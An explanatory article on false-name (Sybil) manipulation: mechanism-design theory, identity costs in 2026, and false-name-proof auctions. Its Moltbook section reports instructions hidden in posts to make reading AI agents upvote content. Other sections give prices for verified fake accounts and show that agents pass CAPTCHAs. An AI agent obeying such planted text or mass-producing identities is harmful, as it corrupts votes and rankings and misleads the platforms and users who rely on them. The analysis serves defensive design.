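# False-name manipulation when AI agents can create identities at almost no cost

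## What false-name manipulation is

False-name manipulation is the use of several names by one person or organisation to get a better result from a system. For example, an auction site takes bids from anyone with an email address, a shop averages star ratings across accounts, and a web poll adds up votes. The operators of these systems don't see who is behind each account, so the systems work as intended only while each account roughly corresponds to one person.

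Sometimes the number of names far exceeds the number of people behind them. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). About 9.3 million of the fakes used invented names, and one 19-year-old college student submitted most of those with automated software.

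In research on this problem, a *mechanism* is a rule that turns submitted bids, votes or ratings into an outcome. An *identity* is a name or account that a mechanism counts as one participant. A *principal* is the person, firm or other actor whose interests one or more identities serve. A *Sybil* is an extra identity controlled by a principal who already has one, and creating Sybils is a Sybil attack. In these terms, the student was one principal with several million identities.

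### Mechanisms and honest reports

The theory of mechanisms began with the simpler worry that people with one name each will lie. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, described a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) on the economics award he shared that year. A rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The messages carry private information, which people have reasons to misrepresent.

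*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays her own bid. One bidder values the item at $100 but bids only $70, hoping to get it for less. A more cautious rival who values it at $90 bids $80 and wins, so the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

The temptation disappears if the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid then determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she can do no better than bid her true value, whatever the others do. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* when no participant ever gains by reporting a false preference. The second-price auction is strategy-proof, and so is a majority vote between two options, since voting for the one you like less can't help you.

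A designer can consider only truthful mechanisms, those in which honesty is each participant's best strategy, without giving up any achievable outcome. This is the revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard first formulated in 1973. Any mechanism in which each participant has worked out a best strategy can be given a go-between that asks people for their true preferences and then plays their best strategies for them. Lying to the go-between would only lead it to play the wrong strategy, so honesty is best, and the outcomes are the same as before. Therefore, if no truthful mechanism reaches some goal, no mechanism does, which is how theorists can prove that a goal is out of reach under any rules.

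### The definition

Strategy-proofness covers lies told under one name. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) extended the theory to bidders who have several names. In its model, each bidder privately knows what the goods are worth to her and which identifiers, such as email addresses, she can use. No identifier belongs to two bidders, and the auctioneer does not know which identifiers belong to the same bidder. A bidder may submit a different bid under each identifier or leave some unused.

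Write θ for a principal's true preferences, R for the reports of everyone else, f for the mechanism and u for what the outcome is worth to her. In an auction, u adds up everything that any of her identities wins and subtracts everything they pay. The mechanism is *false-name-proof* if

u( f(θ, R) ) ≥ u( f(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ, R) )

for every θ, every R, every number of identities k ≥ 1 and every choice of reports r₁ to rₖ. In words, reporting once and truthfully is at least as good as any set of reports under any number of names.

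With k = 1, the inequality is strategy-proofness. For k ≥ 2, it rules out gains from extra identities. If k = 0 is also allowed, meaning the principal stays away, that case of the inequality is *participation*, the property that no one is ever worse off for taking part. The condition must hold for every R, including those that contain other people's Sybils, so a principal facing a false-name-proof mechanism doesn't need to work out which of her rivals are real.

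A strategy-proof mechanism can still be vulnerable to false-name manipulation. In a majority vote, one person who prefers A and faces two who prefer B can open two more accounts and win three to two. Auctions of several goods at once can also be vulnerable, since a bidder sometimes pays less by splitting one bid between two names. A second-price auction of a single item is not vulnerable, because an extra bid from the same principal never lowers the price she pays and may raise it.

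Writers differ on what the term includes. Yokoo and colleagues count participation as part of it. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007) treats the two separately for elections and lets the additional votes differ from the voter's first. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) also distinguishes a weak form, which forbids gains only from exact copies of one's own ballot, from a strong form, which covers any extra ballots. In one of its examples, the rule picks voter 1's least-preferred option whenever voter 1 votes and keeps the status quo otherwise. Copying a ballot never helps anyone, but voter 1 would usually do better by abstaining, so participation has to be a separate condition.

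The revelation principle still holds when people can use false names. Private information then includes the names a person could use, so in general a truthful mechanism would have to ask about those as well. Yokoo and colleagues show that the designer can skip this question whenever the outcome she wants does not depend on how many names each person could use. She can then consider only false-name-proof mechanisms, because if none of them achieves a goal, no other mechanism does either.

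### Auctions, networks and Douceur's argument

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, of the Japanese telecoms company NTT, published a first version of their work in 1999, when internet auctions were new. They noted that bidding under false names online is easier than colluding with other bidders, because another email address costs little.

The same problem arises in network security, where it is called a Sybil attack. Douceur gave it that name in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. Douceur was concerned with networks in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another. These networks keep copies on several machines so that one bad machine does little harm. If one machine poses as ten, all the copies may be on that machine.

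Without a trusted authority, a computer on such a network can judge whether two identities belong to different machines only by testing them itself or by relying on the word of identities it has already accepted. A useful test is a task that one machine could not do for two identities at once, such as solving two hard puzzles within one time limit. But an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ρ identities. If the test is easy enough for an old laptop, the owner of a data centre can pass as thousands of identities. All identities must also be tested at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can pass one test, free the machine and pass the next, without limit.

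Vouching does not solve the problem. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, an attacker who holds q identities can vouch for as many more as it likes. If honest members run their tests at different times, even a weak machine can present a new identity to each group of q members. Among 1,000 honest members with q = 10, it obtains 100 identities.

Without an authority, a network can therefore establish that identities are distinct only if participants have nearly equal resources, all identities across the network are tested at the same time, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are attackers. Douceur held that no large network can meet these conditions. Some systems that seemed to work without an authority relied on one indirectly. Those that identify a machine by its internet address depend on the body that allocates addresses, and a change in the addressing rules can remove the protection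 without anyone noticing.

The argument makes a strong case that an authority is necessary but doesn't explain how the authority should do its job. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* makes this criticism and adds that in practice somebody has to confirm by hand or in person that each applicant gets only one certificate, which is slow and may be costly. Resource tests have a further weakness when the aim is to count people, because they measure machines, which a principal can rent.

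### Collusion, impersonation and cloning

Yokoo and colleagues describe false-name bids as a very restricted kind of collusion. Ordinary collusion involves several principals with separate budgets and aims, so each must gain or be paid off, and any of them can defect. False-name bidding involves only one principal, whose identities share a budget, so one identity can take a loss to benefit another, and none will inform on the rest.

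A mechanism that prevents collusion may still be open to false-name manipulation, and the reverse is also true. A mechanism is group-strategy-proof if no group of bidders can change their reports so that some member gains and none loses. Suppose a seller posts a fixed price and draws the winner by lot from everyone willing to pay it. No group gains by misreporting, but a single bidder gains by entering the draw under ten names. Yokoo and colleagues also give a case in which bidders gain by colluding but nobody gains from a second name. Two bidders compete for two goods. Each values a favourite at 10, the other good at 9 and the pair at 18, and their favourites differ. Under the VCG auction, which charges each winner the harm done to the others, honest bidders each win their favourite, pay 8 and gain 2. If both pretend to want only their favourite, they pay nothing and gain 10 each.

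Impersonation means acting under the name of someone who exists, and the auction model excludes it. The net neutrality comments included both invented names and, in more than 8.5 million comments from a campaign funded by the broadband industry, the names of real people. Impersonation has a victim who can complain, and passwords or digital signatures stop much of it. A false name belongs to no one else, so it has no such victim, and it passes a signature check because its signature is genuine. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents accountable, groups both under "spoofing" but distinguishes an adversary that presents credentials it does not control from one that runs a swarm of distinct, valid agent identities.

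Cloning differs from a Sybil attack in that it adds candidates rather than voters. A clone is a candidate so similar to another that every voter ranks the two next to each other, and under some voting rules adding one can change who wins. Checking voters' identities doesn't prevent this, because every ballot may come from a different, genuine voter.

### Who counts as one principal

A principal is defined by its interests, which makes some cases hard to classify. Suppose a friend bids for you at an auction. If you stay out and she bids on your instructions with your money, there is one principal with one identity, and nothing is wrong. If you bid as well, her account becomes your second identity, a Sybil, even though a real person opened it. If she wants the item herself and the two of you agree to keep the price low, you are colluding. The cases differ in whose preferences the bid expresses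 and who gains when it wins. Friends often fall somewhere in between, doing a favour or keeping a share, and the formal model can't represent this because it assigns each identifier to exactly one bidder.

One user's AI agent might start fifty sub-agents to work in parallel. If they all act through one account, the mechanism correctly counts one participant, however many programs the user runs. If each sub-agent registers and votes, one principal has fifty identities, forty-nine of them Sybils. If the user didn't intend this, it is not manipulation in the strict sense, but the count is just as wrong. No current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains.

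Two copies of one AI model, one working for Ana and the other for Ben, are the reverse case. Both copies may submit the same bid, but Ana and Ben are two principals because they gain and lose separately, and counting them as one would deprive one of them of a vote. Similar behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a Sybil. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) makes a related point about reports of fact: identical reports can come from independent observations, very different ones can be reworkings of a single observation, and it is not always possible to tell which from the reports alone.

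The principal chooses the reports and collects the total gain, so counting programs would miss the incentive. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, shows this for a mechanism that trades indivisible goods without money. Any single identity's influence on prices fades as the market grows, so lying under one name stops being worthwhile. The same guarantee holds for principals if and only if each one's share of all identities shrinks towards zero. A principal who keeps a tenth of the identities can still gain from coordinated false reports, however large the market.

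Older theory took it as given what counts as one participant. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) points out that people who build AI systems have to specify this. If a person or firm owns the agents, they can all be counted as one participant. There would be no such ready answer for a copyable AI system that counted as a principal in its own right.

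### Prevent the extra names or survive them

One of the two kinds of defence that Conitzer and Yokoo describe is to check identities, by asking for a social security number, setting puzzles that are hard for computers, or limiting registrations per internet address. A weak check, such as a limit that stops one person from opening a million accounts, may be enough against spam, but in an auction or a close vote two or three extra names can decide the result.

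The alternative is to let people use as many names as they like and choose a false-name-proof mechanism, meaning one under which extra names bring no gain. This requires no identity documents, but it leads to worse outcomes. For example, deciding an election by coin toss is false-name-proof, but it ignores what the voters want.

How much either defence has to achieve depends on what a name costs. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) observe in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* that ordinary mechanism design implicitly treats the cost of a second identity as infinite. Research on false names mostly treats it as zero. In real systems the cost falls in between, so an identity check can be imperfect as long as it makes an extra name cost more than its user can gain from it. As names become more expensive, a mechanism can also respond more freely to votes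 or bids.

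## What an extra identity costs in 2026

An extra identity costs its principal something at four points. She has to register the account, confirm a phone number or email address, pass whatever test the site uses to keep out machines, and then keep the account looking like a separate person for as long as the mechanism requires. Adding these up gives a rough price:

p = (r + v + h) / s + m · t

Here r, v and h are the costs of registering, verifying and passing the test for humans, s is the share of attempts that succeed, m is the monthly upkeep, and t is the number of months. Dividing by s adds the cost of accounts that the site rejects, if the principal has to pay for those too. A web poll that accepts votes from new accounts has t = 0, while a site that counts only accounts with a year of activity has t = 12.

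AI agents have pushed r, h and m towards zero. They have had much less effect on v where verification needs a SIM card, and they can't produce a passport, a second body or a cash deposit.

### Registration and tests for humans

Software could fill in registration forms long before AI agents existed, as the student who filed millions of net neutrality comments showed. Agents save the labour of writing a new script for each site, since they can work out how to fill in an unfamiliar form. Confirming an email address adds almost no cost, because many providers offer free addresses.

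The usual obstacle to automated registration is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for computers, such as reading distorted letters or picking out photos of buses. These puzzles stopped separating people from machines before the current generation of AI models. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people complete 14,000 puzzles of the kinds popular websites use. People got between 50% and 85% right, depending on the puzzle. Programs described in earlier research got 85% to 100% right, usually in less time.

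Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) solved every image puzzle they met in Google's widely used reCAPTCHAv2, where earlier attempts had managed about 70%. They also found that the system relies heavily on cookies and browsing history, so it mostly tests whether a visitor looks like an established user. Harder puzzles would also stop more real people, many of whom already fail. Online surveys that use similar tests to screen out machines have the same problem.

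Even a perfect CAPTCHA would do little against false names, because it shows that a human is present but not that it is a different human each time. One person solving a puzzle every 15 seconds could get 1,000 accounts past it in a little over four hours.

### Phone verification

Most large platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and vendors openly sell the use of numbers that can receive those codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, December 2025) studies this market with data from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of one verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

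The researchers found seventeen sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the ten largest. The index uses four of these at a time and keeps others in reserve, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). A script collects the price and number of verifications available for each pair of country and platform. The averages give more weight to pairs with more verifications available, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*. Only sellers that published their prices and stock openly qualified. This excluded one of the largest, which charged more, so the index may lean towards cheaper sellers.

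These are averages for one verification between 25 July 2024 and 27 July 2025:

| Country (average over platforms) | Price | Platform (average over countries) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
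| | | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

At these prices, verifying 1,000 accounts costs $100 with British numbers and $4,930 with Japanese ones. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Prices also vary by platform. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, thought stricter vetting might explain the higher prices on messaging apps.

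A country's strict rules on phone numbers protect a platform only if the number's origin matters there. A fake Facebook account with a Russian number can post about an American election, and few readers will notice. For a mechanism open to the whole world, the price of an extra identity is therefore close to the price in the cheapest country it accepts.

Prices before elections fit this explanation. The researchers tracked prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The average price rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see an account's phone number and so its country. They found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The researchers suspect that influence operations caused the rise by buying local numbers, but the index covers prices and stock, so it can't show who the buyers were.

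The listed price also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. When the team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with numbers from one large seller and more than 90% with numbers from another. If a buyer paid the US average of $0.26 for every attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 with the first seller's numbers and at most $0.29 with the second's. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Platforms can often recognise and block virtual numbers, but a number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's.

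Physical SIM cards are the expensive part of phone verification, but one card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover its cost from popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then earn what they can from the other platforms. A small site that adds phone verification may therefore gain less protection than it expects, because sellers have already paid for the cards.

In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to outlaw SIM farms, the racks of SIM cards that these sellers operate. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 the sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers. The Russian average of $0.08 therefore predates these changes. Sellers based in Russia still offer numbers from other countries.

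Some manipulators can buy likes and other engagement instead of accounts. A NATO-affiliated research centre found in 2022 that €10 would buy about 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments, which works out to about a tenth of a euro cent per like. If a ranking simply counts likes, an extra "participant" costs that much, far less than opening a new account, because the seller reuses the same accounts.

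### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, shows what happens when names are free. It opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only, most of which ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act on its owner's behalf. The agents post, comment, vote on each other's posts and build up a score called karma, while people watch.

Within days, Moltbook displayed a count of 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz then found that the site had left its database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) reported that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents and had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI rather than a person with a script.

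One of those people was Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the site. Reports differ on how many agents he registered. The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All* put the number at about 500,000, while *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he had directed his own AI agent to register 1 million. He said he could do so in minutes, according to *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026).

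If all of Nagli's registrations were in the total of 1.5 million, he accounted for one third to two thirds of it, and the average for everyone else would fall from 88 agents per owner to between about 29 and 59. Either way, the average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had, and the total is an even poorer guide to how many people took part.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from the site's first eight months for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. By 6 October, only 184,909 agents, about 12% of the registered accounts, had ever posted or commented. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that.

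Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, counted 55,932 active agents over the first fourteen days, fewer than De Marzo and colleagues found in a single week. The two studies used separately collected data, and 39% of the comments in Li's data carried no author name, which may explain part of the gap. Both counts also miss agents that only voted. Such agents can still change a ranking, so a low count of active writers does not show that the other 88% were harmless.

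Li also found agents whose names differed only by a sequential number, a sign that one operator had registered them together. This naming pattern was only weakly associated with how the accounts later behaved. It suggests that an operator could coordinate many accounts, but doesn't show that she did.

In the clearest case of coordination, just four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of the total in Li's data at that point, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. After the platform intervened, their share fell to 0.5%. Li first attributes all four accounts to a single operator but later says there may have been several operators, because the comments varied more in content than those of ordinary accounts.

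That detail matters for detecting Sybils by their writing, because a language model can give each account its own style at almost no cost. Here the text suggested that the accounts had different operators, but their timing revealed the connection.

### Upkeep

Running many accounts by hand takes work because each one needs a history, its own manner and replies that make sense. Past influence operations depended on human staff or brittle automation to post, reply and adapt quickly enough to seem real (Tran 2026, *Lessons from Moltbook*). An agent can now do this for many accounts at once. Roozenbeek says a sophisticated bot can run a campaign through hundreds of fake accounts, and researchers had already uncovered a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

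Keeping an account active still costs money. Suppose, for illustration, that running one account costs a cent a day in computing. Six months then adds about $1.80 to a phone verification that cost $0.29, so the waiting period accounts for most of the price. When verification is cheap, requiring a long period of activity can raise the price more than adding another check at sign-up. That advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and an operator who runs accounts in advance can have old ones ready when she needs them.

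Moltbook also provides some evidence that interruptions make extra identities harder to keep running. After the security breach, the site closed for 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li sorted accounts by how regularly they posted, reasoning that an agent left alone runs on a fixed schedule while a person prompts it at odd times. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li concludes that accounts with attentive owners came back first. But Li also reports a high share of regular posters in the days after the restart, and explains it by saying that agents on a schedule didn't need to be reconnected. The two explanations conflict, so the effect of the forced login remains uncertain.

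Of the 629 Moltbook accounts that Li classified as running on their own in the initial period, 474 posted nothing afterwards. Their owners had little reason to keep them running, since an agent on Moltbook earned them nothing. They would have a reason if the agents could post reviews of a shop or vote on decisions about money.

A principal can also use identities that belong to other people. Moltbook's database exposed the login keys of every registered agent, so an attacker could have posted as any of them. Tran describes a second method, hiding instructions in a post or comment so that agents that read it follow them. An assessment of the site's first 72 hours found 506 such attempts, most from one actor, and some could have led agents to upvote posts. An agent influenced this way is a genuine participant with its own owner, so a check for extra identities wouldn't flag it.

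### What agents cannot supply

The costs that have not fallen come from requirements outside software. Somebody has to buy a physical SIM card, and in countries with photo-ID rules each card can also be traced to a person. A passport or national ID corresponds to an entry in a government's records. An AI model can produce a convincing picture of a passport but can't add the entry, so checking the records protects against forgery much better than checking an uploaded photograph. A face or an iris belongs to one body, so a principal who has already used her own must recruit, pay or deceive somebody else.

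With a deposit, the cost depends instead on whether the site returns the money. Suppose a site holds $50 for each account for a year. At 5% interest, an account that survives costs its owner $2.50, while one that the site catches and penalises costs the full $50. One thousand accounts would tie up $50,000. Deposits make false names expensive without requiring anyone to prove their identity, but $50 is a heavier burden for a poor honest user than for a rich manipulator.

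### The cost ratio

A price alone doesn't show whether a mechanism is safe, since a ten-cent identity is cheap to someone who stands to gain $1,000 and expensive to someone who stands to gain 11 cents. The *cost ratio* c is the price of one extra identity divided by what the outcome is worth to the manipulator:

c = p / V

Suppose an online poll will decide which of two products a shop stocks, and winning is worth $1,000 to one of the makers. If each vote needs a British phone number at $0.10, then c, the cost of an identity divided by the value of the prize, is 0.0001. If the maker needs 20 extra votes to win, they cost $2, or 0.2% of the prize. With Japanese numbers, c is about 0.005 and the 20 votes cost $98.60, or about 10% of the prize. If a shop instead gives every new customer a $5 voucher, a British number gives c = 0.02 and a profit of $4.90 per false name, while a Japanese number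 gives c = 0.99 and a profit of $0.07.

An extra name is generally worth buying if it raises the chance of a favourable outcome by more than c. A manipulator who needs 20 extra votes to have any effect has to compare 20c with the change that all 20 make together. Some voting rules use c directly to decide how far to trust a majority. A designer can estimate p from market prices, but V is harder to estimate because it varies between manipulators and the designer doesn't know who they are. The cautious choice is to use the largest plausible V.

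Most theoretical work does not address this question. Besides the infinite and zero costs already mentioned, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna describe a third assumption, common in research on Sybil attacks, in which one attacker can create identities for little or nothing while every "honest" participant faces an infinite cost. They replace these assumptions with a single model in which every participant can create any number of identities, usually at a fixed price each, and receives what her identities earn in total minus what they cost.

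In their example, participants split a reward of 10 in proportion to the number of names they enter. Each name costs 0.1, and other people have entered three. One name earns 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4, and two names earn 10 × 2/5 − 0.2 = 3.8. Extending the calculation shows that the best choice is 14 names, which earn about 6.8. The cost ratio c is 0.01 here. A second name would stop being worthwhile only if its price rose to 1.5, or c = 0.15.

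The other three participants can make the same calculation. If all four buy names until nobody gains from changing their number, each ends up with about 19. Each still receives a quarter of the reward, or 2.5, but spends 1.9 of it on names and keeps 0.6, compared with 2.4 if everyone had used one name. If names are free, there is no number at which they would all stop, because one more name always increases a participant's share.

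The model treats the price as fixed, but Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note that it would follow supply and demand if participants bought identities from a third party. The Cambridge index covers such a market, and the higher prices on WhatsApp before elections may be an example of this effect. An identity system could also charge more for each additional identity, which would discourage large numbers of false names without making the first identity expensive.

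They also show that a mechanism that is safe when names are free remains safe at any price. A rule that is safe only above some value of c depends on an estimate of c, which can go out of date. In the poll, a rule designed for Japanese numbers would be based on a price 49 times too high if the site began to accept British ones.

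## Auctions for several items

A buyer has no reason to use extra names in a second-price auction of one item. The winner pays the highest competing bid, and extra names let her add competing bids but not remove any. If Alice values a painting at $100 and the best rival bid is $80, she can bid $100 under one name and win it for $80. A second bid from another account changes nothing if it is below $80, raises her price if it is between $80 and $100, and wins the painting for that account at $100 if it is above $100.

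Extra names become profitable when the auctioneer sells several items at once. In a *combinatorial auction*, buyers may bid on bundles as well as single items. Governments use such auctions to sell radio spectrum, and companies use them for procurement and truck scheduling. Bundle bids matter because some items are complements, worth more together than apart. For example, a mobile operator may have little use for a licence in one region without the licence for a neighbouring region.

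### How two names beat one

The VCG auction, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, extends the second-price auction to several items. Each winner pays for the harm she does to the other bidders, which is the total value they would have received without her minus the total they receive with her. If each person bids under only one name, honesty is the best strategy and the items go to the people who value them most.

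Conitzer and Yokoo show how this fails when bidders can easily create extra names. Alice bids $100 for items A and B together and nothing for either alone. Bob values the pair at $80 and also has no use for a single item. If both bid honestly, Alice wins and pays $80.

Now Bob opens a second account and bids $80 for A from one account and $80 for B from the other. The auctioneer sees three bidders, and the combined $160 from Bob's accounts beats Alice's $100. Each account pays for the harm it causes the other bidders. Without Bob's first account, Alice would have won, and the others would have received $100 in reported value. With it, they receive $80, all of which goes to Bob's second account. The first account therefore pays the $20 difference, and by the same calculation so does the second. Bob pays $40 for a pair worth $80 to him. The pair goes to the person who values it less, and the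 seller collects $40 instead of $80.

Each account pays only the difference between Alice's bid and the other account's bid. Bob's bid on B contributes $80 of the $100 needed to beat Alice, so he pays only $20 for A. His bid on A lowers the price of B in the same way.

Bob gains $40 by using one extra name, so a second identity would have to cost more than $40 to deter him. Phone verification at ten cents would not be enough. The auctioneer could instead demand proof of identity from both winning accounts. A later section covers this kind of selective checking.

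A bidder who would have won anyway can use the same trick to pay less. *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) gives an example in which the Hermitage values two paintings at $7 million each, and a rival gallery would pay $4 million for either or $12 million for both. If the Hermitage bids honestly, it wins both for $12 million. If it bids for each painting from a separate account, each account pays $5 million, so the Hermitage saves $2 million.

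### Walking away from a winning bid

Bob honoured both of his winning bids, but a manipulator who can abandon an account has more options. Suppose Alice still bids $100 for the pair, Dan bids $40 for A, and Eve values B at $20 and has no use for A. If everyone bids honestly, Alice wins and pays $60, and Eve gets nothing.

Eve instead bids $100 for A from one account and $60 for B from another. Together these bids beat Alice's, and the VCG prices are $40 for A and nothing for B. Honouring both bids would leave Eve worse off, since she would pay $40 for A, which is worth only $20 to her. But she can collect B for free and abandon the account that won A, leaving the seller with no payment and A unsold.

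Guo and Conitzer (2012), in *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal*, define a stricter property than ordinary false-name-proofness, under which abandoning some of one's identities never helps either. They show that it is equivalent to ordinary false-name-proofness plus the condition that a bidder who reports honestly is never better off because somebody else has joined. The VCG auction violates this condition, because Eve's fake demand for A made B cheaper.

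Bidders have withdrawn winning bids in US spectrum auctions. One obvious remedy is to take a deposit from every bidder. Guo and Conitzer object that a small deposit won't stop withdrawals, while a large one drives away people who could raise the money only after winning. The auctioneer also has to collect deposits from everyone, though only a few will win.

The other remedy is to run the auction again without the missing winner. This can leave an honest winner worse off through someone else's fault, and the rerun may come too late if the goods have expired. A manipulator could also enter many bids, learn from the first result what the others had offered, and then withdraw every bid except the one that does best against them.

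### Why no rule is always efficient

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no rule for auctioning several items, VCG included, can both resist false names and always give the items to those who value them most. Their proof assumes that such a rule exists and applies it to three situations, which are easiest to follow with numbers.

1. Fay bids $100 for A, Gus bids $100 for B, and Hana bids $120 for the pair. An efficient rule sells to Fay and Gus. Fay would still have won with a bid of $21, since $21 + $100 is more than $120, and under the participation property she would then have paid at most $21. A strategy-proof rule can't charge her more for bidding $100, or she would bid $21 instead. So Fay pays at most $21, and so does Gus.
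2. Ivan values each item at $100 and the pair at $200, and his only rival is Hana. An efficient rule gives him both items. He could pose as Fay and Gus and pay at most $42, so a false-name-proof rule must charge him at most $42 when he bids honestly.
3. Jo values each item at $50 and the pair at $100, again against Hana. An efficient rule gives both items to Hana. But if Jo claims to have Ivan's values, she gets both items for at most $42 and gains at least $58. The rule rewards lying, which contradicts the assumption that it is false-name-proof.

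By the revelation principle, the result extends to rules that don't require honest bids. However, the proof relies on bidders being free to stay away, as they are in an ordinary auction. Lesca, Todo and Yokoo (2014), in *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice*, drop that condition for group decisions in which money can change hands, and find rules that are both efficient and false-name-proof. Their example is a software project whose developers have to live with the group's choice of features whether or not they take part.

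### When VCG is safe

VCG resists false names when the bidders' values satisfy a condition called *submodularity*. Write V(S) for the highest total value that a given group of bidders can get from a set of items S. The condition is that, for every group and all sets S and T,

V(S) + V(T) ≥ V(S ∪ T) + V(S ∩ T)

Here S ∪ T contains the items in either set, and S ∩ T contains the items in both. The condition means that an extra item adds less value the more items the group already has. Bob's preferences violate it because, with S = {A} and T = {B}, the left side is 0 and the right side is 80.

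The VCG prices show why the condition is enough. Write U for the highest total value when a set of bidders shares all the items, and Y for everyone except the manipulator. Compare two accounts, 1 and 2, with a single account that places their combined bid. The two accounts together pay more than the single one by

U(Y, 1) + U(Y, 2) − U(Y, 1, 2) − U(Y)

When Bob splits his bid, the expression equals 100 + 100 − 160 − 100 = −60. His two accounts paid $40 in total, while one account bidding $160 for the pair would have paid $100. Under submodularity, each new bidder adds less to the total the more bidders there are. Yokoo and colleagues show that the expression is then never negative, so splitting never saves money.

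The condition holds, for example, when the seller offers identical units and each further unit is worth no more to a buyer than the one before. But it has to hold for the combined values of groups of bidders. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) points to a case in which every bidder's own values are submodular and VCG still fails.

A single bidder with complementary values can make the whole auction vulnerable to false-name bidding. The Hermitage valued the pair of paintings at the sum of their separate values, and it could profit from a second name only because the rival gallery wanted them as a pair. An auctioneer relying on the condition would have to refuse bids like the rival's, but such bids are the main reason to hold a combinatorial auction.

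### Selling whole bundles

The simplest false-name-proof rule is the Set mechanism, in which the auctioneer sells all the items as one lot in a second-price auction. Bidding under extra names doesn't help, for the same reason as in an auction of a single painting. However, the winner may have no use for most of the items.

The Minimal Bundle mechanism wastes less. The highest bidder receives only the items she actually wants, then the next-highest bidder whose items are still available receives hers, and so on. Each winner pays the highest bid by anyone else for a bundle that overlaps with her own. Conitzer and Yokoo illustrate it with four items and five bidders:

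| Bidder | Wants | Bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | $100 | wins, pays $70 |
| 2 | C and D | $80 | wins, pays $70 |
| 3 | B and D | $70 | loses |
| 4 | C | $60 | loses |
| 5 | A | $50 | loses |

Bidder 3's bundle overlaps with both winning bundles, so bidder 3 sets both prices. If bidder 1 bought A and B through separate accounts, she would pay $50 for A, because of bidder 5, and $70 for B, because of bidder 3, for a total of $120 instead of $70. Under this rule, a single account buying two bundles pays the higher of their two prices, while separate accounts pay the sum.

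The total value here is $180, the highest possible, whereas the Set mechanism would give everything to bidder 1 for a total of $100. That mechanism does much worse when many people want one item each. If one bidder offers $100 for all four items and four others offer $99 for one each, the large bid wins and the total is $100 instead of $396.

According to Guo and Conitzer, both rules also prevent manipulation through bid withdrawal. A third rule, the Leveled Division Set mechanism, uses reserve prices that the auctioneer sets in advance. It is false-name-proof but does not prevent manipulation through withdrawal.

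### How much value a false-name-proof rule can lose

The standard measure is the worst-case efficiency ratio, the smallest share of the best possible total value that a rule ever achieves. In *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) proved that with m items no false-name-proof rule can guarantee a ratio above 2/(m + 1). The result covers deterministic rules that treat all items alike, and it assumes that a bidder who wins everything would still win everything if the seller added an item that only she wants.

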